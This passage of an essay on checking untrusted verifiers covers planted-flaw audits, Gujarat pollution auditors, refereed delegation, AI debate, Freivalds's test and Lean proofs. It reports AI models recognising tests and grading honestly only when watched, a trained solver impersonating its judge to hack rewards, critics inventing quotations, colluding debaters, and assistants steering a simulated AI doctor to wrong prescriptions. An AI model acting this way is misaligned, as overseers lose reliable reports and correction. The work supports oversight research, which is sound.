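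The penalty must matter to the verifier. An auditor may fear losing fees or a licence, but an AI model has neither. Its developer can retrain it or stop using it, but this deters the model only if it acts to avoid those outcomes. If a model would lie once regardless of what happens to it afterwards, its *L* is zero.

Known-answer tests are useful even where they deter nobody, because they measure competence. If a reviewer catches all 50 planted flaws, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the reviewer misses fewer than about 6 per cent of flaws like these. If three reviewers check the same 50, the company can also count how often all three miss the same one, which it cannot learn from their ordinary reports. The company should also include some programs it knows to be sound, because a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every planted flaw.

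### Asking a worker to misbehave

In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman worked out how to pay a monitor when only the monitor knows whether it has looked. The 2010 working paper of the same name begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to count the till each night and report any shortage. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a shortage, or for reporting that the money is all there, he will make whichever report earns the bonus without counting. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

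In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortage, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. A weakness is that Bob loses his wage if he reports a real theft on a night when Ann took nothing. He will still report every shortage if Ann is more likely than a thief to have caused it, so her tests must be more common than thefts.

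According to Rahman, airport inspectors face similar tests when their employer superimposes images of bombs on their screens. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand them in.

In Rahman's main worked example, a monitor called Robinson watches a worker called Friday. The owner usually asks Friday to work but occasionally asks him to shirk, without telling Robinson. Suppose Friday is asked to shirk one day in ten, and watching him costs Robinson 1 a day. The owner pays Robinson 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting shirking. If Robinson watches, he earns an average of 2 a day, or 1 after the cost. If he doesn't watch, he earns an average of 1 whichever report he makes. He is therefore equally well off either way, and slightly raising both payments would make watching worthwhile.

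Rarer tests require larger payments. If Friday shirks on request only one day in 1,000, Robinson must get 1,000 for catching him. The owner also loses Friday's labour on test days. Rahman suggests asking Friday to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. That would show whether Robinson was watching, but not whether he was willing to report shirking.

Rahman argues that nobody else needs to watch Robinson. If Robinson departs from his instructions in a way that would change the pattern of his reports, whether Friday worked or shirked, the owner can detect and penalise the change. If the departure would not change the pattern of his reports, whatever Friday did, the reports still expose shirking and the departure does no harm. The argument needs further conditions, such as a limited number of possible actions. It also assumes that Robinson cannot tell shirking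 on request from any other shirking, so he cannot be honest only when the owner is testing him.

The scheme fails if the two men collude. Friday can tell Robinson what the owner asked for, and then neither has to make any effort. Rahman calls this "a notable weakness". He proposes revised payments under which Friday gains nothing by telling Robinson the truth, but concedes that Robinson could still buy the information. He says the owner could design payments that resist collusion if there were a second worker.

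The company would run the same risk if it asked the AI model that writes its programs to insert a flaw occasionally. A colluding writer could give a variable an odd name in every program with a requested flaw. The reviewer would then report only those flaws and still have a perfect test record. The company can prevent this signaling by planting the flaws itself after the writer has finished.

### Checkers who stop looking

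Even honest checkers may stop looking if they rarely find anything. Suppose checking a program costs a reviewer $1 and each flaw found earns the reviewer $50. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 2 per cent of programs are flawed. If authors stop submitting flawed programs because they expect checks, the share of flawed programs falls below 2 per cent, reviewers stop checking, and dishonest authors can start submitting flawed programs again. A reward of $500 would lower the threshold to 0.2 per cent, but no finite reward would lower it to zero.

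A version of this problem arose in blockchains, where a 2015 paper by Loi Luu and colleagues named it the *verifier's dilemma*. The computers that maintained Ethereum at the time, called miners, competed to add the next block of transactions. Each was supposed to check the blocks that others added, but *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) points out that miners received no reward for this. Checking took time that a miner could have spent competing for the next block, but a miner that didn't check might build on an invalid block and waste its work. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) attributes a temporary breakdown of the Bitcoin network in July 2015 to the dilemma.

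Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit, a system in which strangers carry out computations for a fee and other strangers check the results. They considered paying verifiers for each check, but this gives a verifier no reason to check properly. Paying only for errors fails unless verifiers expect to find some. Truebit therefore requires the *solver*, the party that does the computation, to submit a wrong answer in about one task in 1,000. A verifier that reports this forced error wins a jackpot.

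The solver commits to both a correct answer and an incorrect one, without revealing either. A random draw then determines which it must submit. The draw combines the solver's secret number with data that nobody has until the solver has committed, so solvers cannot pick out the tasks with forced errors. Verifiers learn the result of the draw only after deciding whether to object. The customer still gets the correct answer, because the solver must reveal it once a verifier reports the forced error.

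These incentives are expensive. If checking a task costs 1 dollar, a lone verifier needs a jackpot of at least 1,000 dollars to cover the 999 tasks on which it wins nothing. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that customers would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation.

The solver knows before the verifiers do whether an error is forced, so it could tip off accomplices. Truebit discourages this by at least halving the total jackpot for each additional verifier that objects. If two verifiers object, each gets at most a quarter of the full jackpot, so anyone who knows about a forced error has a reason to keep quiet.

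A solver that wants a false answer accepted can leak the opposite information by publishing its secret number, which proves that no error is forced. Verifiers who expect no jackpot may then not bother to check. After Zack Lawrence identified this attack, the designers added a rule that cancels the solver's answer, destroys half its deposit and gives the other half to whoever reports the leak. An accomplice who learns the number privately could also claim that reward, but will do so only if it is worth more than colluding. Teutsch and Reitwießner concede that no penalty can deter every attack, because the system has no way to measure how much a false answer is worth to an attacker, which is the amount *b* in the deterrence condition.

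### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such methods change how real inspectors behave comes from Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hire and pay themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, well below the estimated cost of taking the required measurements. Some auditors apparently did not take them at all.

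Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose about half for a new system that assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits made unannounced visits to re-measure 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

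Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. The results for airborne particles show how many readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, where an auditor inventing a result might place it:

| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Re-measured readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
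| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

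In response, the factories cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. A few very high readings among the factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce one another. For example, re-measurement alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient if factories could still choose whom to hire. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect, but Duflo and colleagues did not assign that change at random.

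Re-measurement is a known-answer test in which the principal finds the answer afterwards. Duflo and colleagues describe it as a good substitute for Rahman's planted misconduct, because pollution varies enough without anybody staging it. Auditors also cannot recognise a test, since the colleges re-measure ordinary readings. The deterrence condition still applies, so if the colleges re-measure one reading in five, the penalty for a false reading must be more than four times the gain from one that goes undetected. The regulator still has to trust the colleges, but its reasons for doing so do not come from the auditors.

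### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

Several American proposals would give AI developers the same power over their auditors that factories had in Gujarat. The government would set safety goals and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify that developers meet those goals. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five of them.

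Supporters of private verifiers argue that they understand the technology better than government agencies and that competition will keep their standards high. An essay in AI Frontiers, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, giving them a financial reason to be lenient. It recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge a developer safe.

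The results from Gujarat support the objection. Competition there drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly, because the customers wanted favourable reports. The results also suggest a remedy for the AI Frontiers proposal that doesn't require insurance. A regulator could assign the verifiers and pay them from a common fund. With insurance, nobody has to plant test cases, because the insurer's loss grows with the harm. But insurance punishes a bad judgement only after the harm has happened, and only if somebody can show who caused it.

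Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. With AI, a regulator would find it harder to prove that a lenient verifier was wrong. A second engineer can measure the smoke from the same chimney with the same instruments, but nobody has an equally standard way to re-measure whether an AI model is safe. Random assignment would also do less to prevent cosy relationships if a few verifiers kept meeting the same few developers.

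### A simulated doctor and its assistants

A principal can also look up the right answer to every case if a trusted source already contains it. Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025), in *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, simulated an AI doctor that consulted four AI assistants about common illnesses. All four were told to recommend the same wrong treatment and to cite vague safety concerns. For high blood pressure, for example, they urged the doctor to prescribe hydroxyzine instead of lisinopril, the standard treatment in the test. The doctor gave a wrong prescription in 98 to 100 per cent of 50 cases, depending on its instructions. When another AI agent checked the prescription against clinical guidelines and could overrule the doctor, every prescription was right.

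Both figures are less informative than they look. Bashir and colleagues counted any departure from the reference answer as a successful attack, even a different dose of the right drug. A doctor that was not told to follow the majority still failed in 98 per cent of cases, and dose errors were common among its failures, so the assistants may not have caused every failure. The reference answers also came from clinical guidelines, so an agent that looked up similar guidelines was almost certain to match them.

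In the simulation, the checking agent could resist a unanimous panel of assistants because it relied on a document they could not alter, so their number made no difference. A principal that has no such document for most of its cases must go back to testing verifiers on a sample.

### Models that recognise tests

AI models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, reported that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being evaluated. The researchers also found evidence that believing they were in a test caused models to take fewer covert actions. Some of the critics that inflated other models' grades in 2026 also appeared to grade accurately when they thought people were watching.

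These tests examined a model's conduct, and a flaw planted among thousands of ordinary programs may be much harder to recognise than a staged temptation. Even imperfect recognition weakens deterrence, though. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90 per cent of planted flaws and never mistakes a real flaw for a planted one. It reports the planted flaws it recognises, so the company can catch it lying only with the remaining tenth. With *b* at 1 and *L* at 20, the company must plant more than 500 flaws for every 1,000 real ones, instead of more than 50. If the reviewer recognises every planted flaw, the company cannot deter it by planting more.

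A good test record is also misleading if the reviewer can recognize planted flaws. A reviewer that catches all 50 may be thorough, or it may have noticed that they were planted. The company could make planted flaws harder to recognize by reusing real ones it found in earlier programs, provided the reviewer had not seen them.

The method from Gujarat avoids the problem by choosing which cases to check after the verifier has reported. If the company examines randomly chosen programs itself, the reviewer has no planted flaws to recognise. With the same gain and penalty, the company must examine more than 4.8 per cent of all programs, or about 480 out of 10,000. If 1,000 of those programs are flawed, 480 is nearly ten times the number of flaws the company would need to plant if the reviewer recognised none of them, but slightly fewer than if the reviewer recognised 90 per cent. Examining a program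 is also harder than planting a flaw in one, because the company has to find the right answer without relying on the reviewers.

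## Schemes that need only one honest verifier

A principal that only settles disagreements between two verifiers has far less to do than one that examines every program itself, provided it can narrow each disagreement to something small enough to check directly. One honest verifier is then enough, because it can expose any false report. A dishonest verifier cannot block a sound program, because its objection will fail the same check.

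### Finding the first disagreement

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum designed a scheme called *refereed delegation* for a client that rents computing power and cannot repeat the work itself (*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, 2011). The client sends the same computation to several servers and is guaranteed to find the correct answer if at least one of them is honest.

Suppose the company wants to know what the payments program charges for a certain order, and the program takes a million steps to calculate the amount. Reviewer A reports 500 yen and reviewer B reports 50,000. Each has a record of the computer's state (everything in its memory) after every step. They agree on the starting state, because the company supplied the order, but not on the final one.

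The company asks A and B for the state after step 500,000. If their answers match, the first disagreement comes later; otherwise, it comes at or before that step. This leaves half the steps to search, and the company next asks about the middle of that half. After about 20 rounds, it reaches a single step where A and B agree on the state before and disagree on the state after. The company carries out that step itself and rejects the report of whoever got it wrong.

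An honest reviewer always wins this search. It gives the true state every time, so the last state on which both agree must be true, and the liar's next state must be false. Each time, the reviewers can send a short fingerprint of the memory instead of the whole memory. The fingerprint is computed so that nobody can feasibly find two states that share one. At the end, the reviewers need to reveal only the part of the memory that the disputed step uses.

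*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype called Quin that applied the method to Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of these protocols is now in commercial use among competing provers. The search can also handle records that are too long to write down. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) shows how to find the first difference between two parties' claimed tables of 2ⁿ entries in *n* rounds. The method uses polynomials, as the two-prover proofs do, to test whether parts of the tables match without reading them.

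With more than two parties, a dishonest one can sabotage the search by reporting the right answer and then deliberately losing. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) prevents this by making each party commit at the start to a fingerprint of its entire run, which the referee uses to check every later answer. Parties with the same fingerprint form a team, and the teams compete in a tournament. An honest party's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of dishonest parties, so with a thousand opponents it plays roughly ten matches.

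*Outsourcing Computation* (2019) applies the search to two self-interested agents. The aim is for both to report the right result at the start, so the search never begins. But it also never begins if both report the same wrong result. If A and B both say 500 yen, the company has no disagreement to investigate and accepts the false answer without checking any steps. The scheme also requires the honest party to have run the program, and checkers tend to stop checking when they rarely find anything.

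### How much weaker the assumption is

Suppose there are ten verifiers, and each is honest with probability one half, independently of the others. At least six are honest only 38 per cent of the time, but at least one is honest 99.9 per cent of the time. The advantage is even clearer when most verifiers are probably dishonest:

| Chance that each verifier is honest | Honest majority, if independent | At least one honest, if independent | Either one, if all ten stand or fall together |
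|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% | 89% | 20% |
| 50% | 38% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 80% | 97% | Over 99.99% | 80% |

The last column could describe ten copies of one model. If the copies are either all honest or all dishonest, a requirement for one honest verifier is no easier to meet than a requirement for six.

Even partial dependence limits how much adding verifiers can help, as it did for unanimous approval. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that something the ten verifiers share makes them all honest, a 10 per cent chance that it makes them all dishonest, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance that at least one is honest then falls from 99.9 to about 90 per cent, and adding more verifiers of the same kind cannot raise it above 90.

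### Debate about claims a judge cannot check

Refereed delegation can establish what a program did with an order, but not whether the program is well designed. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar contest for questions that call for human judgement. Two AI systems defend opposing answers and attack the weak points in each other's case, and a human judge decides who won. The judge only has to understand the point that decides the argument.

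*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. One AI, the writer, makes the change, and another, the critic, claims that a function returns the wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check the version number without reading the rest of the code.

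Irving and colleagues also showed that a judge with moderate time can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect debaters. For example, the claim might be that White can force a win in a board game within 50 moves. Debater A names White's first move, B names the reply it thinks will refute it, and they continue until the game ends. The judge looks only at the final position. If the claim is true, a perfect A has an answer to every reply, and if it is false, a perfect B can always find a refutation. A single prover can achieve the same result, but the known method requires the claim to be in exact mathematical form.

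Perfect play in a debate may require more computation than any real system can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that remove this obstacle for some problems. The number of steps the honest debater needs grows only polynomially with the problem's length, even if its opponent can use exponentially many.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. Debater A claims that a long procedure, which consults human judgement along the way, would answer "yes" at least two times in three. At each step, A estimates the probability of the next result, and B either accepts the estimate or challenges it. If B accepts, the debaters draw the result using a random number that neither controls alone. If B challenges, the judge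 samples that step repeatedly and rules against A if the estimate is too far off. When the claim is true, an honest A wins with probability at least 2/3, whatever B does.

The guarantee assumes that shifting the probabilities of the individual judgements by a small amount shifts the probability of the conclusion by at most *K* times that amount. The judge's work grows with the square of *K* but not with the length of the procedure. Even if *K* is 1, the protocol's formula requires roughly 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one challenge. The debaters must also write out the entire argument in steps that people could judge, instead of exploring only the part in dispute.

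### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debaters can avoid writing everything out by splitting a claim into smaller claims, arguing about one of them and splitting that one again. But a dishonest debater can split the claim so that nobody can find the false part, which is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with prime numbers. Suppose *x* is the product of two very large primes, and A claims that *x* is prime. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the claim is false. But A divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. To refute this, B must pick a range that does contain one. No known method can find the factors of such a number in a reasonable time, so B loses despite knowing that A is wrong.

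The problem of obfuscated arguments doesn't arise in refereed delegation, because an honest reviewer that has run the program knows its true state at every step. An AI critic may have no such record when it checks an argument about whether a program is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments emerged without prompting in earlier experiments.

In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover splits its claim into parts, and the estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The estimator doesn't have to find a flaw in the claim. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this for several levels, and at the last level a human judgement replaces the estimate. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it named the direction of the error correctly.

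Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten parts, only one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument.

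Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep the prover's average reward close to a limit set by how often the prover's answers are right. They also proved that an honest prover can earn a positive reward against any estimator if it can answer every part of its argument correctly and the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a small chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most ρ times as large. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10.

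The first guarantee does not require stability, so a prover cannot gain from a false claim by making the argument for it fragile. However, the protocol also rejects some true claims, because an honest prover may have only fragile arguments for them.

An honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks quickly as an argument gains levels. The reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, which would be easy to lose in the noise of training. The estimator's work also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the main theorem in a version dated July 2026, after three of them found an error in the original definition of stability.

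### Whether debate helps real judges

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for a single answer that may be wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Later studies found no consistent benefit when the judge could see everything the debaters could. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were more accurate when the debating models had trained by debating against themselves.

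*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views, consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of sessions, compared with 8.6 per cent for debate. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, while every debate included a debater arguing for the right answer.

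*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements and then read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 after). The debate group started below chance, which was 50 per cent, so some of its gain could have come from people abandoning a false belief and guessing.

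Debate helped AI judges less. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. A single honest verifier is of little use if it gives in to the majority before the principal hears its objection.

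Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model answered programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. The critics in those pairings were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges checked much less for themselves after a critic had responded. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement in any pairing. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result is consistent with refereed delegation, where the principal checks an objection instead of taking it on trust.

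### Training debaters to win

A debater that learns to win may learn to fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the solver argued alone, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60 per cent of the way through training, it did so almost every time, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

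Adding a critic prevented most of this. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the solver alone and 77.3 per cent for a solver trained with the answer key. It also stayed near its peak, which matters because a principal without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* found a similar effect on ten programming questions without training. When the solver produced 20 answers and submitted the one the judge liked best, it won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the critic's best objections in the same way gave no significant further gain.

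The critic can fool the judge too. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so they limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably produce players that fool the judge by default, unless designers restrict them. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that learning through debate can lose a disproportionate amount of accuracy if the judge is not fully reliable.

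### When both debaters want the same false verdict

Debate is supposed to prevent collusion by giving the debaters opposing rewards. One gains whatever the other loses, so no bargain over the reward can leave both better off. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that without opposing rewards, debaters have an incentive to work together at the expense of accuracy.

The protection fails if the debaters care enough about something other than winning. Suppose a debater gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing, but both debaters also gain *v* if the company accepts a flawed program. A critic that exposes the flaw gets 1, and a critic that lets it pass gets *v* − 1, so the critic does better by staying silent if *v* is more than 2. The company can raise the stakes of the debate, but it doesn't know how large *v* is. Dalrymple expects that two superintelligent debaters would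 probably collude, which amounts to saying that they would find such a common interest and trust each other to act on it.

Verification is especially difficult when the verifiers are copies of one model. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single model played both solver and critic, and the rewards for the two roles always added up to 1, apart from penalties for length and format. A model that maximized the total would gain nothing by exposing its own mistakes, so even a slight incentive to favor the false answer could keep it from exposing them.

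Some researchers propose that advisers cooperate instead of opposing each other. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows that opposed debaters can teach a learner less well than cooperating ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their differences instead of debating. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. Cooperation may suit honest advisers with a weak judge, but it removes a dishonest pair's incentive to expose each other.

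Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing collusion directly. They told the solver to give wrong answers and told the critic to steer the judge to the wrong verdict, which meant defending the solver's mistakes. They also weakened the judge. Training on opposed rewards still led the solver to ignore its instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instructions. The critic still convinced the judge of invented errors in correct solutions.

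Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because the models were following an instruction and had not learned to mislead. The test also could not detect debaters that oppose each other honestly in training and collude only on the program that matters to them.

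## Checks that do not depend on anyone's honesty

Two debaters who both want a false verdict can mislead the judge, because the judge relies on one of them to object. A principal is safer relying on claims it can test directly, with much less work than they took to produce. The test gives the same protection whether a claim came from an honest expert or a thousand colluding AI models.

### Checking a multiplication with coin tosses

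Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found a simple test of this kind in the 1970s. It checks the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry in the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top-left entry of their product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7, or 19, and the whole product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A prover claims the product is C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

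The checker tosses a coin for each column to get a list *r* of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times *r*. If C were the true product, the two would always match. Here they match for only two of the four possible lists:

| Coin tosses *r* | A × (B × *r*) | C × *r* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
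| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

At least half of the lists expose any false product, whatever its size. Suppose an entry is wrong, and the coins for every column except that entry's have been tossed. Changing the last toss from 0 to 1 shifts the discrepancy in the entry's row by the size of the error, so the discrepancy cannot be zero for both values. A false product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent trials with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

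Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Each trial of the check takes about 3 million steps, so twenty trials take about 60 million.

Collusion does not help the provers, because at least half of the lists will expose any false product, no matter how many provers worked together or how long they spent choosing it.

The test assumes that the provers cannot predict the coin tosses. If they knew that the checker would use (1, 1), they could change the first row from (19, 22) to (20, 21), which has the same total, and pass. The test also assumes that the checker does its arithmetic correctly. The principal can confirm both assumptions without asking the provers anything, because they concern its own coin and calculator.

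### Questioning a single prover

Freivalds's test works for one kind of calculation. Interactive proofs with a single prover extend the idea to every problem in PSPACE. They rely on the *sum-check protocol*, which lets a prover convince a checker that a formula's values over an enormous number of cases add up to a claimed total.

For example, the formula *xy* + 2*x* + 1, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1, has the values 1, 1, 3 and 4. These add up to 9, but the prover claims that they add up to 10. The checker first asks for a formula in *x* alone that gives the total over both values of *y*. The correct formula is 5*x* + 2, which gives 2 and 7. Since these add up to 9, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 6*x* + 2, which gives 2 and 8.

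The checker now picks a random number for *x*, which need not be 0 or 1. If it picks 4, the prover's formula gives 26, so the prover must defend the claim that the original formula, with *x* set to 4, adds up to 26 over the two values of *y*. The true total is 22. The prover therefore has to lie again when asked for a formula in *y*, and sends 8*y* + 9 instead of 4*y* + 9. The checker picks 5 for *y*. The prover's formula gives 49, but the original formula gives 29 when the checker puts in 4 and 5, so the checker rejects the claim.

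A prover that sends a false formula escapes detection in that round only if the formula agrees with the true one at the number the checker picks. If no variable appears squared or to a higher power, both formulas are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once. If the checker picks at random from a million numbers, the prover's chance of escaping in any round is therefore at most one in a million. A formula with 50 variables has about a quadrillion cases, but the checker needs only 50 rounds, so it accepts a false total with probability at most 1 in 20,000. Picking from a wider range of numbers would reduce this further.

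This method uses a single prover, so it does not need the isolation that the two-prover method required. The guarantee holds even if that prover is a group of colluders with unlimited computing power. However, the checker can no longer verify the harder problems in NEXP, and an honest prover still has to do the enormous calculation.

### Programs that come with a proof

In the late 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code*, a way to check programs from unknown suppliers. The recipient publishes a rule, for example that a program must never read memory outside its own area. The supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient's software works out from the code what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof line by line. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the recipient rejects it unless the proof still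 fits, in which case the altered program also obeys the rule.

Checking proofs from an untrusted system is practical because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. But Metamath, a system for writing mathematics in a form that computers can check, has a checker only 300 lines long, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

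Lean, a more widely used system, is a *proof assistant*, a program that helps people write such proofs. Its *kernel*, a small core, checks every step and rejects any that does not follow, so the people and AI models that look for a proof can be careless or dishonest without harming the result. One project listed on Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, accepts work from strangers because the kernel checks it. By the project's own account, eight people and an uncounted swarm of AI agents produced 2,349 verified proofs in under two weeks, with "no trust required".

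In the payments case, the company could write a rule that the program must charge exactly the price of the order, and ask an AI model for a program with a proof that it follows the rule. The company would then not need to trust the three reviewers on that point. A program that turned 500 yen into 50,000 would break the rule, so nobody could prove that it followed it.

However, the proof shows only that the program obeys the rule, and the rule may be wrong or incomplete. If the employee who writes the rule believes that every currency divides into hundredths, and so requires the program to multiply each price by 100, the faulty program obeys the rule and the checker accepts its proof. If the rule does not mention card numbers, the program could also charge the right amount, send the customer's card number to a thief, and still pass the check.

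### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians now face the principal's problem on a large scale, because AI models produce proofs faster than people can read them. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results by one of its models, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes as a 249-page document. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the same model also translated each argument into Lean. The model's approval of its own proofs would have been very weak evidence, but Lean's kernel checks every step, so the translations are strong evidence even though the same model wrote them.

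On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) and, in late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

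OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised another 14. The blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the three withdrawn papers were in a group without Lean proofs.

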